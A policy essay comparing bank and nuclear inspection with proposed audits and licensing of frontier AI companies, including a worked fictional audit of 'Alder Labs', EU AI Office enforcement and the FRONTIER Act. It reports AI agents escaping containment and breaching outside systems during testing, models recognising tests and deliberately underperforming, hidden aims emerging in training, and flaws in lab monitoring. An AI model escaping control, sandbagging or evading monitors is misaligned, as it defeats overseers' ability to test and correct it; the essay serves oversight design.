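A bank's founders apply to a state banking department or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for a charter. They usually also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since a new bank has no record, officials look at the business plan, the financial forecasts, the money the founders have raised, and the past conduct of the people who would run it. The process can take several months or more than a year.

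The regulator does most of its work after the bank opens. Examiners can read loan files, accounts and internal reports, and question staff at any level. The largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year, while smaller state banks have an examination every 12 or 18 months. Under a system called CAMELS, examiners score each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give an overall score.

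The bank learns its score but may not publish it. Secrecy lets examiners be frank without setting off a run on a weak bank, and makes it easier for managers to share bad news. A bank with a poor score pays more for deposit insurance and may have trouble getting approval for a merger. But depositors and journalists cannot check whether the regulator scored a bank fairly.

Silicon Valley Bank in California failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with the state, published a review of its own conduct the next month. It found that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had then failed to make it fix its problems quickly enough. Examiners had documented many of the bank's weaknesses, and it had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable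 banks.

### State and federal examiners compared

It is normally hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or simply oversees healthier companies. Many American state-chartered banks allow a fairer comparison because state examiners take turns with examiners from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. The law sets the timetable, so the change of examiner doesn't depend on the bank's condition.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the scores that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their sample was state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a score of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010. Amit Seru, one of the economists, said the results also held for banks with scores of 4 and 5. The study left out nationally chartered banks, which always have the same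 examiner.

*Inconsistent Regulators* compares the scores banks received from federal and state examiners, who took turns inspecting them and were supposed to apply the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's score almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the states then reversed part of the effect by raising scores more often. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reproduces a chart that tracks the scores across these alternating inspections.

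Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad and overdue loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. The stricter examiners probably made banks admit losses they had been slow to recognise, since it seems unlikely that the loans themselves got worse whenever a federal team arrived.

There is evidence that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal ones too strict. Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a bank's state examiners were relative to the federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. States with lenient examiners also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence, because states with struggling economies may have both more failures and more reason to go easy on local banks.

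In their 2013 version, the economists attributed the gap partly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

### The European AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, a company does not need a license to release a general-purpose AI model. It must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, when a model reaches the law's threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office checks the paperwork when it chooses to, so the company does not have to wait for a review before release.

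The Office's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) covers the technical access that companies must give, the choice of outside experts and the steps that lead to a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can order a model's withdrawal or recall (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

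So far the EU's AI Office has mostly requested information from companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

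The more serious inquiry concerns last summer's breaches, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office asked about every time a model had escaped containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*), but the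 Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers.

The Office has a small staff for this work. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test models itself. It has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford professor as lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The panel contributed questions to the inquiry into the breaches.

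The breaches also exposed a gap in the law. They happened before the Office's powers took effect, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them because they happened during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply to testing itself, but says they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies' lawyers prevail, the Office will have no authority over models during testing.

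### What carries over to AI

Stationing inspectors on site is probably the practice that would transfer best to AI companies. An inspector could watch training runs, read the records of failed tests and talk to engineers without making an appointment. Such inspections might have prevented some of the summer's breaches. Anthropic's models reached real targets because a testing contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and an inspector could have checked that connection. The right to inspect would have to cover contractors, as the FDA inspects a drug maker's suppliers. An inspector would have had less chance of stopping the breach at OpenAI, where the agents exploited an unknown flaw in the company's internal software.

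The agency would also need authority over models before release. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that companies often use their most capable models internally first, while most rules tied to products take effect only at release. By contrast, a company needs an NRC licence before it can load nuclear fuel.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. A bank's business may look much the same from one examination to the next, but an AI company could replace its main model several times in 18 months. Mehta, who borrows his design from bank regulation, wants oversight to work in periods of weeks to a few quarters. The agency would also have to decide which updates require a new review, as the FDA does when it separates major manufacturing changes from minor ones. If the agency counted every update as major, its staff could not keep up, but if it counted only a few,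 a company could change a model substantially after approval.

Statisticians broadly agree on how to read the result of a drug trial, which compares treated patients with untreated ones on an outcome chosen in advance. There is no comparable agreement on which tests show that an AI model is safe. Mehta notes that some models can recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do worse. A dangerous ability could then go undetected by the standard test, as the contaminant in heparin did.

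Outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff, which makes their results harder to interpret. Mehta suggests a measure that discounts testing hours accordingly:

testing score = sum over testers of (hours × independence × access)

Independence and access are each scored up to 1. A tester with full access to the model's internals scores 1 for access, and one who can only send it questions scores 0.2. So 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send questions count as 200, the same as 200 hours by one with full access. Mehta calls the access values placeholders and accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer. The measure could still help an inspector compare two companies' claims about testing, but not decide whether to approve a model.

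If a regulator gave AI companies CAMELS-style scores, it would be hard to measure statistically how lenient its inspectors were, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Economists could measure the leniency of state bank examiners because the rotation covered thousands of banks. The agency could still have two teams examine the same company in turn and investigate whenever their findings differed. This would help it notice an inspector who had become too close to a company, and would supplement conflict-of-interest rules and a limit on how long inspectors are assigned to one company.

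Inspection also does little good if regulators don't act on what they find. NRC staff suspected a problem at Davis-Besse months before the plant shut, and examiners had 31 open warnings against Silicon Valley Bank. Both regulators had enough access to see trouble but gave the company more time. Mehta proposes deciding some responses in advance, so that a model that crosses a set danger threshold in testing automatically faces tighter controls. This would make delay harder, but officials would still have to choose the threshold and trust the test.

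## How would the agency audit a company that applies for a licence?

The 2023 framework would let the oversight body audit applicants but sets out no procedure, so Congress or the agency would have to write one. A fictional company, Alder Labs, can show how an audit might work. It has trained a general-purpose model, Alder-4, which its engineers already use to write software. It wants to sell access to the public and needs a licence first. The steps it goes through come mostly from drug approval and reactor licensing, and all the figures are fictional.

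### Filing the application

Alder first registers with the agency, giving it the names of its owners and contacts, the addresses of its offices and data centres, and a list of every model it is training, using or selling. The full list matters because AI companies rarely run a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds the flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier version elsewhere, such as a research model or one adapted for a particular customer. Alder lists eleven models, only one of which it wants to sell.

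Alder submits its application with the registration. The main document is a safety case for selling Alder-4 to the public. An official then spends two weeks checking that the application is complete, without judging the evidence. Alder has left out its test results for the model with the safety filters switched off, so she sends the file back. The agency's deadline starts to run only when the missing results arrive. Otherwise, a company could file an incomplete application early and use up the agency's review time while finishing the work.

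### Reading the documents

Auditors then compare the file with the four programmes that the framework requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that outside evaluators could request, from brief assurances to full internal reports. A licence audit would need the full reports.

For risk management, the auditors ask for Alder's list of known hazards, its release checklists, and the minutes and messages that show who approved each release. A company would fail if nobody had the power to stop a release, or if it had released a model above its own danger threshold without the safeguards it had promised. Alder's policy requires the head of safety to sign before each release, but on two of the last five, the signature is dated a week after the release.

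For pre-deployment testing, they ask for complete test reports, including the methods, the pass marks and any results that Alder left out of its public summary. They check which version of the model Alder tested and rerun a sample of the tests. Alder would fail if it tested a different version from the one it plans to sell, reported only its best runs, or could not reproduce its results. A bad score would fail Alder only if the law or the agency's rules set a pass mark, because the framework doesn't set one.

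For data governance, the auditors want to know where the training data came from, what Alder filtered out, how much hazardous material got past the filters, and who can see customers' conversations. A training set is too large to read in full, so the auditors run their own searches for material that should not be there. Failures would include large amounts of data of unknown origin, filters whose effectiveness nobody had measured, and data that Alder had promised to delete but was still using.

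To check incident reporting, the auditors compare the reports Alder sent to the authorities with its internal logs, customer complaints and monitoring alerts. A reportable incident that appears only in the internal logs is a failure, and so is a late report. The result depends on how the law defines an incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Under a definition that narrow, a company whose model made a serious escape could report nothing and still pass. CSET has suggested its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms from AI, as a starting point for classifying incidents.

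Many of these documents contain trade secrets. Alder would still have to give them to a regulator with legal power to demand them, but the agency would be limited in what it could do with them. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information when the public requests records. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets that a company submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality. A company that files under rules allowing disclosure has a much weaker claim to compensation. Congress would therefore do well to decide in advance which parts of an audit report will be public.

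### Choosing which records to check

Alder has 10,000 records of safety tests and monitoring alerts, far too many to read, so the auditors take a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the records is deficient, for instance because someone closed an alert without investigating it. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such records are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one deficient record is:

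1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of a company's records are deficient, auditors who check a random sample of 150 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one deficient record. If only 1% are deficient, the chance falls to 78%, and the auditors would need to check 299 records to get back to 95%. The chance would also be 78% if 2% of the records were deficient but the auditors recognised the fault only half the time.

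A clean sample of 150 therefore shows that a deficiency rate of 2% or more is unlikely, but not that Alder's records are sound. The sample could also easily miss a rare but serious event. If only one of the 10,000 records contains evidence of a dangerous escape, a random sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Auditors would have to look for such events directly, by reading every record in the most serious category and following up staff complaints.

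The calculation fails if Alder chooses the records, because *p* is then the share of deficient records in the pile that Alder hands over, rather than in all its files. If the company has removed every bad record, *p* is zero, and the auditors will find nothing whether they read 150 records or 5,000. If Alder removes only 180 of the 200 deficient records, the chance of finding at least one of the remaining 20 in a sample of 150 falls from 95% to about 26%. A helpful manager who picked out the best-organised files would have much the same effect without any dishonesty.

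The agency should therefore draw the sample itself. Alder would first hand over a numbered list of all its records, and the auditors would then pick numbers at random. The list might be incomplete, so they would need to check it against something Alder doesn't control, such as the bills from the company that rents it computing power, which show how much it used. If the registered models account for only 80% of that computing, Alder would have to explain the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting, along with random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers, for audits that aim to detect deliberate concealment. In their scheme, auditors doing a shorter audit assume that the sampled areas are representative.

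Auditors could also disclose more about how much their evidence covers. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) requires them to state what share of the key records comes with a declared scope, and grades the evidence by whether tampering would be detectable. It also calls for auditors to report their detection limit and false-alarm rate together, because an auditor could avoid missing any problem by flagging everything.

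### Interviews and the visit

The auditors also interview Alder's staff and watch its systems at work, because its documents may not match what it actually does. One engineer tells them that management cut the testing period for the last release from three weeks to four days, which explains a gap in the test reports.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that staff often know things that nobody has recorded, and that auditors can compare their accounts with the official one. It also warns that employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move sensitive discussions to channels the outsider can't see. It adds that companies are reluctant to hand over documents because sharing them may make them subject to court orders for disclosure, and that tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

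Two pilots in 2026 showed that visits to AI companies can reveal real faults. In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one researcher to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August and also found flaws in its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilots don't show how many faults a visit misses, and both companies had agreed to take part.

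Because such access is voluntary, its terms vary. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, desks and tools like those of its own risk staff, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. A statute could set the same terms for every applicant and give the agency access to architecture and customer data where a test required them. Legal advice to the company would normally remain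 off limits.

The agency would also need a legal right to enter. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. This warrant is easier to get than a police warrant because the inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation, only a reasonable inspection plan that picks businesses on neutral grounds. A judge can issue it without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

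The Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but it reads this exception narrowly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of close regulation, so the agency shouldn't count on the exception. Under *Patel*, a business must also normally get a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when officials demand its records.

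These limits matter little while Alder's application is pending, because the agency can refuse the licence if the auditors can't get in. They matter more once Alder has the licence. Congress could make access for inspectors a condition of every licence, as it is for reactors, and specify the hours, places and subjects of inspections. A court would be more likely to accept a condition with clear limits than an open-ended right to search. The condition would not bind the company that owns Alder's rented data centre, so the agency would need separate powers to inspect the data centre and subpoena its bills.

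### Testing the model

Auditors with query access can send questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer does. One clear success proves that the model can do something dangerous, but failures don't prove that it can't, because a different question might have drawn out the ability. Auditors can learn more if they also see the model's reasoning and can turn off the filters that block dangerous requests, but they are still judging from outputs.

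*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that any audit needs at least query access, partly because it provides evidence about the actual system and still works after the developer changes the model's design. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for adding internal access, together with documents such as code, training data and the company's own test results. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The newer question is how much each extra kind of access improves an audit.

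Goyal and colleagues measured this in three experiments. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing power.

In the first experiment, an auditor estimated how much each of 1,650 small models' average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and computing power reduced the auditor's error much more than internal access did. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the models' outputs.

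In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only the final answer scored 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no amount of extra data or computing helped. With full access to the model's internals, the average score rose to about 0.7. An agency that can only query a company's servers therefore cannot reliably tell from the answers whether the company has switched them.

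The third experiment tested whether auditors could tell when large language models were lying. Auditors who saw part of the model's internal activity scored higher with 100 examples (0.92) than auditors without it did with 3,000 (0.90). Auditors with both the internal view and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. But the best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. A lie detector that works well in the laboratory could therefore give an agency false confidence.

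The first two experiments used models far simpler than Alder-4, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what access each question requires than for predicting how accurate a real audit would be. They suggest that the agency should choose the access it asks for according to what it is checking. For a bias check, Alder could let the agency run more queries instead of opening up the model, but auditors need to look inside the model to check that Alder's answers are genuine.

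Internal access also lets auditors retrain a copy of the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Companies worry that this access could expose the model's weights, which would let a competitor or a thief run the model. One compromise, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any analysis on the model without copying its weights. Even with complete access to the model, the auditors would still need documents and interviews with staff to learn how Alder uses it, who can override its safeguards, and whether anyone reads the alerts.

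Some models can recognise tests, so a good result may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Auditors can make tests more like ordinary work, compare the results with records of real use, and examine versions saved during training as well as the finished one. Charnock and colleagues note that signs of hidden aims can appear partway through training and then disappear. None of these methods is reliable enough for the agency to treat a good result as proof of safety.

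The time allowed for testing affects what evaluators can find. The EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests and look for obvious problems, but they can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. The agency would also have to consider cost. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI tools they used to help read the records cost about $400,000.

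Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Duration and estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
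| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has seen before |

They recommend the limited level for all frontier developers and, soon, the moderate level for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. It seems a licence decision should rest on at least the moderate level, because an audit at the limited level takes most of the company's statements at face value. $1 million is a small part of what Alder spent on training, but a start-up would find it much harder to pay.

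### Findings, correction and decision

The auditors send Alder their draft findings and give it two weeks to correct factual errors, but it can't rewrite the conclusions. The final report has three findings. The late signatures are a serious one, because Alder's main check on releases did not work. The other two are monitoring alerts that were closed without explanation and test reports that left out failed runs.

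Alder has 60 days to fix these problems. It changes its release software to block any launch that lacks a signature, and has someone re-examine the closed alerts. The auditors then come back and try to launch a test model without a signature. Without this second visit, the agency would have only Alder's word that the problems were fixed. After the pilot at OpenAI, the company told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

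An auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion because the company has refused access. If the company has no adequate reason for refusing, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as established practice in financial auditing allows. Licensing makes this simpler because the applicant has to prove its case. If Alder won't let the auditors see a system, it hasn't shown that the system is safe.

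The agency could then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Alder gets a licence with conditions. Alder may sell Alder-4 through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, but may not publish the weights, because nobody could recall them. It must report monthly on its alerts until three reports in a row are clean. If the agency later wanted to withdraw the licence, federal law would generally require it to give Alder written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, except in cases of wilful violations or threats to public safety.

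It would be harder for the agency to fine Alder, for example for selling access while its application was pending. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the Seventh Amendment gives the defendant a right to a jury. *Atlas Roofing* (1977) allows in-house penalties under workplace safety law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it, so it's uncertain which decision would govern penalties under a new AI statute.

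On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court partly clarified when an agency can fine a company without a jury. By 8 votes to 1, it upheld the procedure the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used to fine AT&T and Verizon. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the procedure "does not offend the Constitution". According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the Court upheld it because a company doesn't have to pay until the government has won a fresh trial before a jury. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* adds that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the statute.

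Congress could copy this arrangement. The agency would assess Alder's fine and publish its reasons, and if Alder refused to pay, the government would take it to court. This could take years, so the penalties of up to $1 million a day in current bills would put less immediate pressure on a company than they appear to. The power to refuse or suspend a licence would probably be more effective, since *Jarkesy* was about money penalties and agencies have long made licensing decisions themselves.

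Alder could appeal against a refusal or a condition, first to the agency's leadership and then to a federal court. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would help Alder in court. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. If Congress used the framework's phrase and required licences for "sophisticated general-purpose" models without defining the term, Alder could argue that its model wasn't covered, and the court would give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

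Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, within limits that courts enforce, and courts still defer to agencies on factual questions, such as whether Alder's tests were adequate. A careful statute would therefore tell the agency to define covered models by rule and would list the factors it must consider. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a general approval system for AI, modelled on those for aviation, medicines and nuclear power, would be constitutional. That seems right for licensing in general, but particular inspections, fines and definitions would still be challenged in court.

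### Changes to the model, and use before release

Three months after getting its licence, Alder gives the model the ability to run programs unattended on a customer's computer. The model's weights are the same, but it can do much more damage. Brundage and colleagues point out that even small changes around an unchanged model, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can materially change how easily people can misuse it or how likely it is to fail in a harmful way. They want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no agreement on what counts as material.

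Suppose Alder makes 60 updates a year, and a full audit takes six people 20 working days, or 120 staff days. Auditing every update would take 7,200 staff days, the full-time work of about 33 people for one company. If a short review took five staff days, reviewing all 60 updates would need one or two people. Alder could notify the agency of minor fixes, get a short review for new tools or weaker safeguards, and face a full audit for a new model or a large jump in test scores. The company would have an incentive to call every update minor, so auditors should also check a random sample of those it labelled that way.

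An audit before sale would come too late for some risks. Alder's engineers had been using the model for months before the company applied. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it, since OpenAI had not released the model involved.

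The agency could require a licence before training, before internal use or before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment and eventually may need approval. A rule at the training stage would be the hardest to apply because there would be no finished model to test, so the agency would have to rely on predictions, the company's security and its past conduct. Approval before internal use would let auditors test the model while it was still inside the company, but they would have to work quickly because researchers want to use a new model as soon as it works.

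Auditors could reduce the delay by working alongside the company. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can test saved versions of a model during training without holding up its release, and they recommend a continuous presence over occasional visits. A permanent team wouldn't have to learn Alder's systems again for each application. But it would need more staff than periodic audits, and its members might grow too close to the people they inspect.

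Congress would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses its own deadline. If the licence took effect automatically, a company might answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. If the application lapsed instead, an understaffed agency could block a model without giving a reason. A sensible compromise might let Alder continue limited internal use under monitoring, with no sales until the agency decided. The agency would also have to freeze the version under review because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the company releases a different version from the one the auditors tested.

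## Could private auditors do the inspecting?

Private accountants audit every company listed on an American stock exchange, and the government lets aircraft makers' own engineers approve much of the work on new planes. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would put an AI security office in the Commerce Department, would extend this approach to AI. A private firm can usually hire scarce specialists faster than a government office can, and pay them more. But the inspected company normally chooses and pays the inspector, and evidence from other industries suggests that this makes inspectors lenient.

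### The two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, each large frontier developer would hire an auditor every year to report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, describe any serious departures and assess its internal controls, including whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority. The auditor would not judge whether the framework itself is good enough. A company that fully followed a modest framework would get a clean report, so the value of the audits depends heavily on the minimum requirements that officials set for frameworks.

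Under the bill, the company and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the company could still hire a different auditor the following year. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

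Auditors would have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. However, the developer could make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits would protect trade secrets, but auditors without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

The bill would require very large developers, its top tier by revenue and AI spending, to have both the annual audit and a licensed private verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Engineers can estimate some of those quantities, but weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death is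 a political judgement, which a private firm would make first under the bill.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get a finding softened before the government sees it. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to file another report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

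The IVO could recommend corrections, and the Under Secretary's regulations would determine when the company had to make them. The IVO itself could not fine the company or stop a release.

### Pay, immunity and secrecy

The bill is surprisingly loose about the IVO's own independence. It bans fees that depend on results for the annual auditor but not for IVOs. It also sets no cooling-off period, so an IVO's lead assessor could take a job at a company a week after signing the report on it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, and could license only applicants that have shown their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That requirement will be hard to apply to a business whose customers are all AI companies.

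IVOs would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. If one carelessly approved a model that later helped someone shut down a power grid, the grid's owners could not sue it for their losses. Families of people who died could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. Without this immunity, few organisations might apply for a licence, because the bill concerns disasters that cost more than $1 billion, and a claim of that size would bankrupt any existing evaluator. But the threat of a lawsuit is also one of the few pressures that would push a paid inspector to be strict.

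The main remaining pressure on an IVO is the risk of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the company had ignored it. This gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing. The threat is weaker if there are only two or three IVOs, because revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody qualified to assess it. The section's fines apply only to developers, but an IVO that knowingly misled the government in a report would break the Act and could lose its licence. Prosecutors could also charge it under the general federal law against false statements.

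The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. The versions sent to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, but journalists and researchers could not. Outsiders would have little way to check whether the inspector had been fair, as with bank examiners' scores. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry, though.

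### State laws and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act as introduced aims to displace state laws including Illinois's audit law, S.B. 315, and the frontier-safety statutes in California and New York, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an assembly member who worked on both laws, pointed out that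 evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

The voluntary White House accord of September also encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An auditor might check that a safety procedure exists, while an evaluator tries to make the model misbehave. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December. The companies undertook to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much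 they could see or whom they would report to.

### What the company's choice of auditor does

A simple calculation shows why it matters who chooses. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $1 million a year from Alder Labs, the fictional developer from the previous section, and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report would raise the chance that Alder goes elsewhere by 40 percentage points, so honesty costs the IVO an expected $2 million. A lenient report costs it something only if someone finds out. If the chance of that is 2%, and losing the licence would cost $30 million, the expected cost of leniency is $0.6 million. In general, leniency pays when

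*d* × *V* > *c* × *L*

where *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, *V* is the value of the client's future business, *c* is the chance that someone detects a lenient report, and *L* is the loss if they do.

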